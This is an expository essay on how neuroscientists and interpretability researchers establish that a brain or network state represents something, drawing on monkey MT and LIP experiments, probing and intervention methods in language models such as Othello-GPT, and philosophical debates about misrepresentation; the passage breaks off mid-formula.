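Suppose the network gets 90 apples in 100 right, and an engineer holds the unit at "off" while showing the network the apples. Several things could happen.

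The network might reject every apple, and so be right about only the 50 unripe ones. We would expect this mistake if the later layers treat "off" as a sign that an apple is unripe. The engineer could strengthen the case by forcing the unit on for an unripe apple and checking whether the network accepts it.

The network might still get 90 right, in which case the later layers either ignore the unit or can get the same information elsewhere.

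Or the network might start to give meaningless outputs for all apples. The unit clearly matters in that case, but perhaps not because of the information it carries about the apple. Many later calculations might depend on the unit having some moderate value, whatever the apple is like.

In a 2022 article that Yetman quotes, the philosopher Rosa Cao says that changing a representation should change behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". This requirement distinguishes the first outcome from the last. Worse performance after damage is weak evidence on its own, since almost any system will get worse if enough of it is broken.

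Even the first outcome leaves open what the unit carries information about, because a network that judges ripeness by colour would also reject everything when its colour unit was off. Both kinds of evidence are needed, since the intervention shows that the network uses the unit and the measures in the table help to establish what the unit carries information about.

### Pushing a monkey's judgement

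The classic demonstration that a brain uses information concerns MT, the motion area that did much worse than V1 in decoding studies. MT neurons that prefer the same direction of motion sit together in columns. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) brings together three sets of experiments on MT, each of which supports a different conclusion.

In all of them, rhesus monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots. On each trial, some percentage of the dots moved together in one direction while the rest moved at random, and the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. The monkey got a drink for a correct answer. The experimenters made the task harder by reducing the percentage of dots that moved together.

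Newsome and colleagues first destroyed a few square millimetres of MT with a toxin. The monkeys then needed three to eight times as many coherent dots as before to judge the direction of motion, but only in the half of the visual field that the damaged tissue served. Their ability to judge the tilt of faint stationary stripes did not change. The deficit was therefore specific to motion, but as the researchers point out, it does not show what MT contributes. In principle, MT could supply a constant background input to another area whose signals determine the judgement.

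They then recorded from 60 MT neurons while the monkeys did the task, and calculated how well an observer could judge the direction of motion from the firing of one neuron and an imaginary partner that preferred the opposite direction. For 76% of the neurons, the observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. So MT carries enough information to account for the monkeys' performance. On its own, this decoding result would not show that the monkeys' brains use that information.

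Salzman, Britten and Newsome then combined the two. They placed an electrode in a column of neurons that preferred one direction of motion, such as upward, and passed a tiny current through it on a random half of trials while the dots were visible. If the monkey's judgement depends on the direction these neurons signal, the current should make it report upward motion more often. If the neurons only provide a general drive, there is no reason to expect the errors to favour one direction.

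They tried this at 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it shifted the monkey's reports towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. If shifts in either direction had been equally likely, at least 29 of the 30 would have gone that way about three times in a hundred million. The effects were also large. In one experiment the current had the same effect as adding 7.7% more coherent dots to the display, and in another, 20.1% more.

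Several details make the result hard to explain without reference to motion. In one case, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, on either side of a boundary between columns, shifted the monkey's reports in opposite directions. The effect shrank or disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons respond to. The preferred directions and the required eye movements both varied from site to site, so the current is unlikely to have simply triggered an eye movement. This is the kind of intelligible change that Cao asks for, in which an experimenter who knows what the neurons respond to can predict which way the animal will err.

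Pohl and colleagues mention an experiment on place cells that meets the same standard with a different method. While an animal slept, De Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) stimulated a reward pathway each time a chosen place cell fired. When the animals woke up, they headed for the spot where that cell normally fires. Since they had been asleep somewhere else during the stimulation, the spot could only have become attractive through the cell activity that represented it.

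### Silencing a region that tracks the decision

MT sends signals towards the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Many researchers have taken the ramp of activity in LIP to be the monkey's running total of the evidence. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues tested whether monkeys need LIP to decide.

They began by recording from both areas and calculating choice probability, which measures how well a neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice among trials with the same stimulus. A value of 0.5 means the firing predicts the choice no better than chance. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP would have seemed the more likely site of the decision based on correlation alone. They then infused muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and used nearby electrodes to confirm that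 the cells were silenced.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7%, not significant |

Judging by the published statistics, any true loss from silencing LIP was probably under about 10%. Silencing also didn't make the monkeys favour one side, or rely more on the early or the late part of the display. The drug clearly had an effect, because in a separate task where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9 percentage points less often. Katz and colleagues suggest that the ramp in LIP may be feedback from wherever the decision happens, or a by-product of long training.

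They also considered whether LIP normally matters but other areas take over when it fails. They found no signs of recovery within or across sessions. Performance still did not clearly change when they put both targets on the side served by the silenced hemisphere, so that the other hemisphere's LIP could help less.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, came to a different conclusion. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, after mapping where the relevant neurons were, and analysed the earliest trials separately. In the first hundred trials of the first session, all four monkeys made fewer choices towards the affected side. Two monkeys were judging moving dots, and the other two which of two targets had appeared first. In most sessions the bias faded over a few hundred trials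 and had nearly gone by the five hundredth, although the neurons remained silent. The bias was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. An experimenter who averaged over whole sessions in well-practised animals could easily have missed it.

This makes it likely that LIP contributes to these decisions, at least at first, but it is much less clear that it does so by keeping a running total of the evidence. Silencing LIP made the monkeys reluctant to choose one side and had an inconsistent effect on how well they could tell the stimuli apart. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the bias to a change in how likely or valuable one option seems. They argue that silencing only one hemisphere should produce a bias, because the intact LIP on the other side still has the evidence for both options. That may be right, but a mild neglect of one side of space would produce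 the same bias even if LIP had nothing to do with evidence.

Stimulation could in principle settle this, as it did for MT. Jeurissen and colleagues cite a study in which applying a current to LIP slightly biased monkeys' choices and changed their response times by about the amount expected from extra accumulated evidence. Katz and colleagues object that electrical stimulation can also activate connected areas, and that the results fit several other explanations.

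LIP carries information about the decision, and the best evidence suggests that it has some causal role, but whether the brain uses this information as a tally of evidence remains open. A single correlation with choice may also have several sources. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes recordings of local field potentials (voltage changes that pool the activity of many cells) in four monkeys, before and after silencing MT or V4, a visual area involved in form. The study separates the parts of a decision signal that could drive the choice from those that could not, and assigns them to different frequency bands.

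### Removing information from a network

Intervening on an artificial network is easy, so the main difficulty is specifying what to change. Harding specifies this in more detail than anyone else whose criteria appear here. Her information criterion is satisfied if a probe can predict a property well on new examples. Her use criterion concerns what happens to the network's output when one removes the information about that property and leaves everything else alone. Both removing the information and leaving everything else alone are hard to define.

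To take information out, one has to know how the later layers read it, and nobody does. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for the later layers. She suggests restricting them to ones that are linear, and to the smallest that do the job. A probe g converts an activation vector h into probabilities for each value of the property. An edit a meets her "ablate" condition if it leaves every such successful probe less certain than before:

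H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

To leave everything else alone, the edit must also barely change what probes for any other property Y predict:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. An edit that does both is an ablate intervention. If it makes the output worse "in an expected way", the network uses the information.

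Her example of an expected change comes from a reviewer. A language model has to continue "the man with the children", and it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the two should end up near 50% each. If the model instead switched to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", its answer might now be wrong, but it would still be treating the subject as singular, so we could conclude nothing about number from the edit. This is close to Cao's requirement, applied to the removal of information.

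Harding's definition also reveals a flaw in the test on the apple unit. The best probe is as uncertain when the unit is on as when it is off. Switching the unit from on to off therefore replaces one message with the opposite one and, by her standard, removes no information. To leave the probe undecided, the engineer would have to set the unit to a value between on and off that it never takes by itself.

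Harding acknowledges that no experiment can check every probe or every other property. She recommends training many probes, controlling for any property that might plausibly explain the behaviour, and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. It also helps to use inputs that separate properties that usually occur together. The further an experiment falls short, the weaker its evidence. The experiment that removed grammatical role from BERT took out nearly every dimension, so it almost certainly affected other properties too.

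Whether a result counts as "expected" is partly a matter of judgement, and a researcher who sees the result first can usually find a reason to call it expected. To guard against this, researchers can write down their prediction beforehand, including the inputs on which nothing should change. Harding treats a change on those inputs as a sign that the edit has disturbed something else.

### Yetman's four conditions

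Yetman covers similar ground with less formality. On his account, a state R of a system represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

1. Information: R carries information about the feature.
2. Exploitability: the system is able to make its behaviour depend on that information.
3. Behaviour: exploiting the information enables the system to behave robustly with respect to the feature, meaning that small changes in circumstances don't upset it.
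4. Role: R is a working part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

He presents these conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether all are necessary. Without the role condition, nearly everything would count as a representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but nothing its owner does with ink depends on the map, so the map does not represent the ink.

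Apart from Harding's requirement that a state be able to misrepresent, which Yetman leaves out, their accounts differ mainly in scope. Harding asks whether a network uses information for a given task, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical. Yetman thinks this is too narrow. Someone with a map of Toronto can get from any point in the city to any other, and the map explains all of those journeys. A test on a single task could miss this wider usefulness, or give too much credit to a state that helps only with that task. But Yetman admits that robustness has no fixed threshold and depends on the range of situations one wants to explain, so his account is still partly relative to a task.

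His treatment of exploitability seems too generous. He argues that if a small probe can read some information, the much more complex network must be able to exploit it, just as an adult can follow a trail of clues that a child has followed. But a trained network's later layers are fixed. They could have learned to read the information if training had rewarded it, but the past-tense experiment by Ravichander and colleagues shows that networks often keep information that training gave them no use for. The probe result shows that the information is readable, which is what Baker and colleagues mean by "usable". Showing that the information also affects the network's behaviour and plays the required role takes an intervention.

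### Editing an Othello board

Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts were lists of moves, such as A4, E6, B3, with no rules and no picture of the board. Given the start of a game, the model's next move was legal up to 99.99% of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it again on data that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games.

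Success on unfamiliar games makes it unlikely that the model is looking up stored sequences, but it does not show that the model keeps track of the board. Yetman compares the model to someone who gets home by an unfamiliar route. That person may have a map in their head, or they may have a habit of turning right that happens to work in their town.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board from the model's activations, labelling each square as black, white or empty. Only nonlinear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, and a linear probe then worked. This is probably because the model predicts moves for both players in turn. Which moves are legal depends on which pieces belong to the player about to move, and a fixed direction for "black" would have to switch between "mine" and "yours"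 after every move. Hazineh and colleagues (2023) also found that the board can be read linearly.

Nanda and colleagues then added a vector to the model's activations at each layer to change a chosen square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, while leaving the transcript unchanged. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. Suppose a row reads "mine, yours, yours, empty", so playing on the empty square is legal. If the edit turns the first piece into one of the opponent's, that move no longer traps the other two, and the model should stop predicting it unless another line makes it legal. Nanda and colleagues found that the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

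This is stronger evidence than most removal experiments offer. The edit changes the represented state of one square, and the rules of the game determine which predictions should change as a result. A general disturbance would be very unlikely to make the model predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

The same work also found that, as games went on, the model often computed its next move before it had computed the state of the board. This is probably because nearly every empty square is legal late in the game, so a model can do well without tracking who owns which piece. If so, a probe can still read the board state at that point, but the model's choice of move no longer depends on it, so this model uses the board state for some moves but not others.

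### How interventions mislead

Editing a model's activations can put it in a state that it never reaches by itself, and its response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Othello-GPT is an example. The transcript of a game fixes the position of every piece, so after an edit the transcript implies one board while the activations stand for another, a combination that no game could produce.

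The worry is greater for larger edits. Yetman describes how Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, that was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. Holding it at ten times its original value made the model bring up the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even describe itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks that directions like this one appear to meet all four of his conditions. The change in behavior fits the supposed content, but it shows what the later layers do with an extreme value. Showing how much they rely on the direction in normal use would take smaller edits, within the range that ordinary text produces.

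An electric current in the brain has the same problem, since it makes a cluster of neurons fire together in a way that no moving object would. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation studies, describes some reassuring evidence from a version of the motion task in which monkeys could decline to answer and take a small, certain reward instead. If the current had produced a strange or confusing experience, they should have declined more often. But it biased their choices without reducing their confidence overall, much as a real change in the motion plus a little noise would have done.

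An edit can also work through a pathway that is normally idle. Suppose a toy network normally uses unit C to decide whether to accept an apple. Unit A is +1 for ripe apples and −1 for unripe ones, but no later layer reads it. Unit B is 0 for every apple the network receives, although the network would accept an apple if B rose to 1. A researcher who knows none of this picks the sum A + B as a candidate representation of ripeness. Because B is 0 for all these apples, the sum equals A and decodes ripeness perfectly.

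The researcher then takes an unripe apple and raises A + B from −1 to +1. A careful edit along one direction leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged, so A − B stays at −1. This gives A = 0 and B = 1, which turns B on, and the network accepts the unripe apple. The candidate has now passed a decoding test and an intervention test, and the behaviour changed as its supposed content would suggest, yet nothing the network does with ordinary apples depends on it.

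Comparing the edited state with recorded ones would expose the mistake, because no apple ever produces B = 1. Editing A and B separately would also expose it. Another warning sign is that removing the information has no effect. A ripe apple has A = 1 and B = 0. Setting the sum to 0 while keeping the difference at 1 gives A = 0.5 and B = −0.5, so B stays off and the verdict does not change.

Removal can also have no effect when the information is in use, if the system has a backup. Suppose two units both track ripeness and the network accepts an apple when either is on. Holding either one off changes nothing, and the network rejects every apple only when both are off. Yetman compares this to a grease fire and a lightning strike that set a house alight at the same moment. Preventing one would not have saved the house, even though both were causing it to burn down.

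Backups are common in brains and in artificial networks. Yetman notes that some training methods, such as dropout, are meant to encourage them. In the monkeys, the backup seems to have taken over gradually. Compensation can occur even for MT. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (Fetsch, Odean and colleagues, 2018), suppressing MT neurons with light biased the monkeys' judgements only transiently. Jeurissen and colleagues say the recovery occurred within single trials. They conclude that a failure to find an effect does not rule out a causal role. They also cite the opposite danger, that silencing one area can disrupt others that receive its signals, so a loss of function need not mean that the silenced area performed it.

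Yetman is optimistic about networks because a researcher can rerun the same input with a different component removed each time, and the network, unlike a monkey, does not learn between runs. But removing components one at a time cannot distinguish a unit with a backup from a unit that does nothing, since neither removal changes the output. The researcher has to remove units in combination, and 16 candidate units already allow 65,535 combinations. Amnesic probing deals with backups inside a single activation vector. However, a copy of the information that travels by another route, such as the vector for a neighbouring word, would survive unless the researcher intervened at the last step, after all the routes have joined.

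## Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Evidence about information and use does not force us to say that the apple-sorting unit is wrong when it comes on for 5 of the 50 unripe apples, though that seems the natural thing to say. Suppose those five are the only bruised apples in the crop, and bruises also turn the unit on. We could then say that the unit represents "ripe or bruised" and was right about all five. The statistics even fit this description better, since the unit carries 0.758 bits about whether an apple is ripe or bruised but only 0.531 bits about whether it is ripe. It carries a full bit, the most a two-state unit can, about whether an apple is of the kind that turns it on. But if a state represents whatever makes it occur, it can never be wrong.

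According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984, as "the disjunction problem" (a disjunction is a statement with an "or" in it). Suppose that on a dark night someone takes a horse for a dog. The horse has produced the internal state that dogs usually produce. If that state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse on a dark night", and the person has made no mistake. Landau and Keren add that a dog affects the brain through a chain of causes, including reflected light and the image on the retina, and causation alone does not determine which link the state is about.

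If we say that the state represents whatever causes it in good conditions, we need to say why darkness is a bad condition. If the reason is that people make mistakes in the dark, the definition assumes the notion of a mistake that it was meant to explain.

Fodor later argued that horses set off the dog state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, horses would stop too, but if horses stopped, dogs would still set it off. An experimenter could hardly test this, since nobody knows how to cut the link between dogs and a brain state and leave everything else alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* also mention a proposal from Rupert (1999), that dogs cause the state more efficiently than foxes on a dark night do. In the orchard, efficiency gives the wrong answer, because every bruised unripe apple turned the unit on, compared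 with nine in ten of the ripe ones.

### Pressing on the eye

The same difficulty arises in the laboratory. For example, people see spots of light when they press on a closed eye. Do the retinal cells that respond to the pressure represent both pressure and light, or do they misrepresent the pressure as light?

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2023), in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, use this case to test how neuroscientists normally settle such questions. Suppose a neuron responds to pictures of faces. One scientist thinks it represents faces, another ovals, and a third noses. To decide, they would show the participant ovals that are not faces, faces that are not oval, and noses by themselves, and favour the hypothesis that best predicts the neuron's responses.

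That method can be used to compare two hypotheses about the retina. One is that its output cells represent light, and the other is that they represent both light and pressure. The hypotheses make the same predictions for every visual stimulus, but only the second predicts that the cells will fire when someone presses the eye. The cells do fire, so the method favors the second hypothesis, which neuroscientists consider absurd. Alcohol similarly affects the vestibular system, which provides the sense of balance, but nobody thinks this system represents how much a person has drunk.

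Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that no amount of neuronal data can, by itself, decide conclusively between two hypotheses about representation. A scientist who thinks the cells represent light, for example, can count every response to pressure as an error. In their view, neuroscientists reject the hypothesis that the cells represent pressure because they believe the eye evolved for vision. Similarly, pumping blood is the heart's function and making a thumping sound is not, although the heart does both equally reliably.

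Behaviour does not always settle what a receptor's response represents either. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch, and which moves towards whichever receptors are active, so it behaves the same way in both cases. If biologists found that its ancestors' food tended to be near well-lit places, and that moving towards a touch had not helped them find food, they could say that the receptors are for light and that the response to touch is a side effect.

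The claim about neuronal data is plausible for recordings of how a cell responds, but it seems too strong if the data include what the rest of the brain does with the signal. People who press on their eyes report seeing light, and they feel the finger separately through the skin. So later stages treat the retina's firing as a sign of light. That is a reason, even without appealing to evolution, to call the firing a false signal of light when a finger causes it. The sea creature is a harder case because nothing downstream treats light and touch differently.

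Appealing to function can also shift the disagreement to what the function is. Suppose a neuron in the visual cortex responds only to long, rope-like objects, including a garden hose. If its job is to help the animal avoid danger, it may represent snakes, and it is wrong about the hose. If its job is to describe the scene accurately, it represents long shapes and is right. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein say that settling what the neuron represents would require agreement about its function. They suggest that scientists state their views on function openly and look for evidence, for instance in a species' evolutionary history, but they warn against inventing evolutionary stories without justification.

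### Where could a standard come from?

Theories that base content on function have an advantage in explaining error. Their drawback, Godfrey-Smith (1998) notes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, is that an organism's history then affects the content of its present thoughts. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" story, which Landau and Keren retell, illustrates this. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living person. The copy behaves just as the person would, but it has no evolutionary past, so on the strictest versions of these theories its internal states are not about anything.

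Shea accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content, but thinks it would acquire some as it interacted with its surroundings and learned from success and failure. This matters for artificial networks, which also learn without having evolved.

A mechanism's history may still not settle exactly what it represents. For the tongue-flicking frog, the encyclopedia's notes describe a rival hypothesis in which natural selection favoured the visual mechanism for locating black spots, which helped the frog eat because flies look like black spots. On this view, a frog that snaps at a black dot on a screen has seen correctly, even though it gets no food.

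A trained network looks like an easier case, because training repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its score on an explicit objective. Harding therefore thinks that functions are easier to specify for networks than for animals. The apple sorter's objective was presumably to accept ripe apples, which gives a reason to prefer "ripe" to "ripe or bruised".

Language models complicate this because they are usually trained in several stages with different objectives. BERT first learned to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. In Harding's example, researchers then tuned it to judge grammar. Many models also do tasks that nobody trained them for, following instructions or examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Harding finds it unclear whether this kind of learning can establish a function. She adds that whole models also undergo a kind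 of selection, since the less successful ones quickly fall out of use.

Whether a model's state is an error can depend on whether it is judged by the training objective or by the task the model is given. Harding imagines GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, reading "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and being asked who was unwell. It answers "the patient", but when "she" is changed to "he", it answers "the doctor". One explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of existing text. If most doctors in that text were men, a state that leaned towards "male" would have improved its predictions, so by that standard the state may be working as it should. If the task is to work out who a pronoun refers to, the same state is an error, because the sentence doesn't specify the doctor's sex.

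Harding avoids the problem by stipulating the task, so a state represents or misrepresents something relative to the task the researcher wants to explain. This is sensible for an experiment, but it means the researcher sets the standard for error. Someone who thinks the model itself misrepresented the doctor needs a reason to prefer one task to the other.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object to any standard of correctness that lies outside the system. They argue that a frog's evolutionary past can't cause anything the frog does now, because it is not inside the frog, and that only an outside observer could know about it. Following the philosopher Mark Bickhard, they propose that a state is supposed to indicate something only if the system itself could discover that the state was wrong. For example, someone who mistakes a rope for a snake can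 discover the error by looking again and noticing that it has no scales and does not move.

By this standard, an ordinary feed-forward network, which passes its input through a series of layers once, represents nothing. A network trained to judge age from photographs might label a young face with painted wrinkles "old". According to Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, the network made no mistake from its own point of view, because it responded to wrinkles and the wrinkles were there. They simulate a small circuit that can detect its own mistakes. Its "salt" unit turns on when the circuit detects something white. If the circuit then detects tasting but no saltiness, an error unit fires and suppresses the "salt" unit.

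The ability to notice mistakes is valuable, but it does not replace an outside standard. If the saltiness detector has failed, the error unit will fire and the circuit will reject real salt. The circuit's states are then consistent with one another but wrong about the world, and an account that considers only the circuit cannot identify the error. The objection about causes also seems weaker than it looks. A frog's history does not cause its tongue to move today, but it explains why the frog has a mechanism that connects small dark things to tongue movements.

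### Looking for errors in the brain

Once a standard is in place, experimenters can test whether a particular brain state was wrong. They keep the stimulus the same and check whether the neural activity changes when the animal's report does. If it does, the state itself may have been wrong, but if the activity still matches the stimulus, the mistake arose somewhere else.

Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment of this sort from 1998 on MT, the motion area where small currents shifted monkeys' judgements. Two monkeys watched a flat screen on which moving dots formed the image of a transparent, revolving cylinder. Some dots moved one way and some the other, and the monkeys had to report which way the front surface was moving. The flat display is ambiguous, and viewers see the front and back swap spontaneously. The experimenters could remove the ambiguity by adding binocular disparity, a small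 difference between the two eyes' images that creates an impression of depth.

With strong disparity, 68 of 109 MT neurons responded more to one direction of rotation than to the other. For 34 of these, the response to at least one stimulus also varied with the monkey's report, even though the stimulus was the same. Of those 34, 27 fired more when the monkey reported the neuron's preferred direction. If the differences had been equally likely to go either way, a result this lopsided would occur about four times in ten thousand.

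The trials without disparity show that activity in MT can follow something other than the stimulus, but they do not show error, because the display had no correct answer. (The experimenters gave juice on a random 80% of these trials.) The trials with weak disparity are better evidence. In those trials disparity specified the correct direction, and the monkeys sometimes reported the wrong one. On average, the 27 neurons still fired more when the report matched their preference, so their activity departed from the correct answer in the same direction as the monkey's report.

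A misrepresentation requires a wrong signal, not just a missing one. Using brain scans, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher could decode a shape's category from the lateral occipital complex only on trials that people got right. On the other trials, the pattern may have been too weak or noisy to stand for any category. The activity would show misrepresentation only if it resembled the activity for the wrong category, as it did in MT.

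It is still unclear whether the MT activity helped to cause the mistaken reports. It might instead reflect the decision, sent back from some later area, or the monkey's attention, which increases firing in some MT neurons. The experimenters argued against attention because many of the neurons fired more when their preferred direction was at the back, and a monkey watching the front surface would have produced the opposite pattern.

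In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, Krug, Cicmil and colleagues (2013) tested the question directly by passing a small current through MT (also called V5) while two monkeys judged similar cylinders. The current significantly shifted the monkeys' reports at 31 of 48 sites, mostly towards the rotation that the neurons there preferred. In one monkey, two sites both preferred rightward motion, but one preferred it near the animal and the other far away. Stimulating them pushed the reports in opposite directions, so the current was not simply adding a signal for "rightward". In effect, the current put a false signal about depth and motion into the brain, and the monkeys often answered in line with it.

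The link between MT activity and monkeys' reports may be weaker for other stimuli. *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* describes recordings from MT while monkeys viewed overlapping stripes that can look like a single moving pattern or like two transparent ones. The neurons' firing predicted the report hardly better than chance until almost half a second after the stimulus appeared, compared with about a quarter of a second for the cylinders. The monkeys' perception may have changed during a trial. The delay could also mean that the signal was feedback from areas that had already reached a decision, so the cylinder results may not apply to everything MT responds to.

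### Correcting a network

In a network, a researcher can test for error by correcting the suspected state and checking whether the output improves. Harding's test for whether a network uses a property removes information about it. Her test for misrepresentation changes what the information says. Probes again stand in for the later layers. Let g be a successful probe, h the activation vector and q the probabilities that the researcher wants the vector to convey. An edit a is a "modify" intervention if it moves every such probe towards q,

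D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h)),

while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. A "correct" intervention is a modify intervention in which q is the truth. Harding counts h as misrepresenting the property if correcting it improves the network's output "in an expected way".

BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The correct distribution for "waltzes" puts 100% on "noun". Suppose a probe reading the vector at "waltzes" gives 20% to "noun" and 80% to "verb". The divergence D is then log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits. An edit that raises "noun" to 90% reduces D to 0.15 bits, so the edit passes by this probe's measure. The researcher then runs the rest of BERT's calculation with the edited vector. If that vector caused the mistake, BERT should now give a higher probability to "grammatical". If the probability does not rise, the explanation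 fails for that vector, and the researcher can try another layer.

The words "in an expected way" matter because an edit might make BERT more likely to accept any sentence. One check would be to make the same edit for sentences that are ungrammatical for some other reason, where correcting the part of speech should not help. Harding also points out that researchers should use inputs the network handles correctly to show that it uses a property, and inputs it gets wrong to show misrepresentation.

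Her criterion requires only that the state could in principle misrepresent, so a network that never made this mistake could still qualify. In such a network, a researcher could use a modify intervention to push the state towards a falsehood, as Krug and colleagues in effect did with their current. The edits to Othello-GPT's board were also of this kind, since the model's predictions changed to fit a board that did not match the transcript.

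The disjunction problem may still arise here. Someone could say that the vector at "waltzes" correctly represents "a word that can be a verb", and that the later layers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Correcting the vector would improve the verdict on either account, so the experiment can't separate them. Harding answers with her definition, under which a vector misrepresents when the rest of the network interprets it as meaning something false. If the later layers treat "waltzes" as a verb, then the vector represents it as a verb. The same reasoning supports the view that the retina's response to pressure is a false signal of light.

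### Can an account do without error?

Pohl and colleagues do not list the capacity for error among their kinds of evidence. They treat inaccuracy as low sensitivity, meaning that the state removes little of the uncertainty about the feature. Many people are bad at recognising trees, so their thought "that's a beech" is a poor guide to whether beeches are present. Pohl and colleagues suggest that this thought might still be more sensitive to being a beech than to any other feature.

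If sensitivity alone determines what a thought means, mistakes can count as correct. Suppose a wood has 20 beeches, 20 hornbeams (which have similar leaves) and 60 other trees, and a walker thinks "beech" at 15 of the beeches and 15 of the hornbeams. The thought's sensitivity to beeches is 0.22, and its sensitivity to the broader category "beech or hornbeam" is 0.57. By that measure, the thought means "beech or hornbeam", and all 30 were correct. Avoiding this result requires ruling out the broader category, and sensitivity provides no reason to do so. In an experiment, the researcher rules it out by choosing which features to measure, so the standard of correctness comes from the researcher. This may be good enough for describing what evidence neuroscientists collect, which is all that Pohl and colleagues set out to do. It may also help to explain why neuroscientists in Favela and Machery's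 survey were reluctant to say that the face area had made an error about a house, since nobody had told them what the area was supposed to do.

Yetman leaves the capacity for error out of his conditions for representation, and he defends the omission with two examples about maps. Someone who reads a map of Toronto in the normal way will reliably reach their destination. Someone who always holds the same map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to say that only the first person has a map. An inaccurate map can also lead to success. If a map shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly, a driver who keeps to the highways will do as well as one with a perfect map. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false, though one could reply that knowledge involves belief, which can be false.

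Yetman is right that error and failure are different, and a test that looks only for failures will miss some errors. But his examples assume a standard of correctness. He says the second map shows most of Toronto incorrectly, and this must be true whatever happens to the driver. So his argument shows that we can't define error as failure, but not that a state could be a representation without being capable of error.

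The sea creature is also a problem for Yetman's four conditions. Its receptors carry information about touch, the creature can act on that information, it reliably moves towards whatever touches it, and the receptors are part of the mechanism. Yetman regards his conditions as jointly sufficient, so on his account the receptors represent touch as well as light. He could accept this, because nothing in his account prevents a state from representing several features. But then a creature lured away from its food by a touch has not mistaken anything for light.

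The upside-down map raises a related problem. The map is still accurate, and the lost traveller is at fault, because the map has a compass rose and a mapmaker who intended people to read it in a certain way. An internal state has no mapmaker. After the engineer reversed the apple unit, one could say that the unit was wrong about most apples, or that it was a good signal that the later layers misread. Yetman's conditions do not determine which description is correct. On a theory based on how the later layers learned to use the unit, the unit is wrong.

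## Does the thin sense lead to overstated claims?

Suppose an engineer reads that a unit in the apple-sorting network represents ripeness. The network keeps accepting unripe fruit, so she spends a week retraining that unit. If the only evidence came from a probe, and no later layer reads the unit, she has wasted the week. Critics of the thin sense think that scientists often make a similar mistake when they interpret research. The mistake has three steps:

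1. An experiment shows that a state carries information about some feature.
2. The researchers report that the state represents the feature, which is true in the thin sense.
3. They or their readers draw a conclusion that follows only in the thick sense, for instance that the system relies on the state to keep track of the feature, or that the state is accurate.

Philosophers say an argument equivocates when it seems valid only because a word changes meaning partway through. Loose use of "representation" in a title does not show that a paper equivocates. A critic has to find a conclusion that somebody drew and show that no other evidence supports it.

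### Are neural networks converging on reality?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make one of the boldest recent claims about representation in machine learning. They propose that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks are supposedly learning to model the things that cast them.

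Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function that assigns a vector to each input. This is the activation sense, so the definition leaves out content altogether. To compare two networks, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision network turned each image into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. Within each network, they calculated how similar every pair of items was:

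K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

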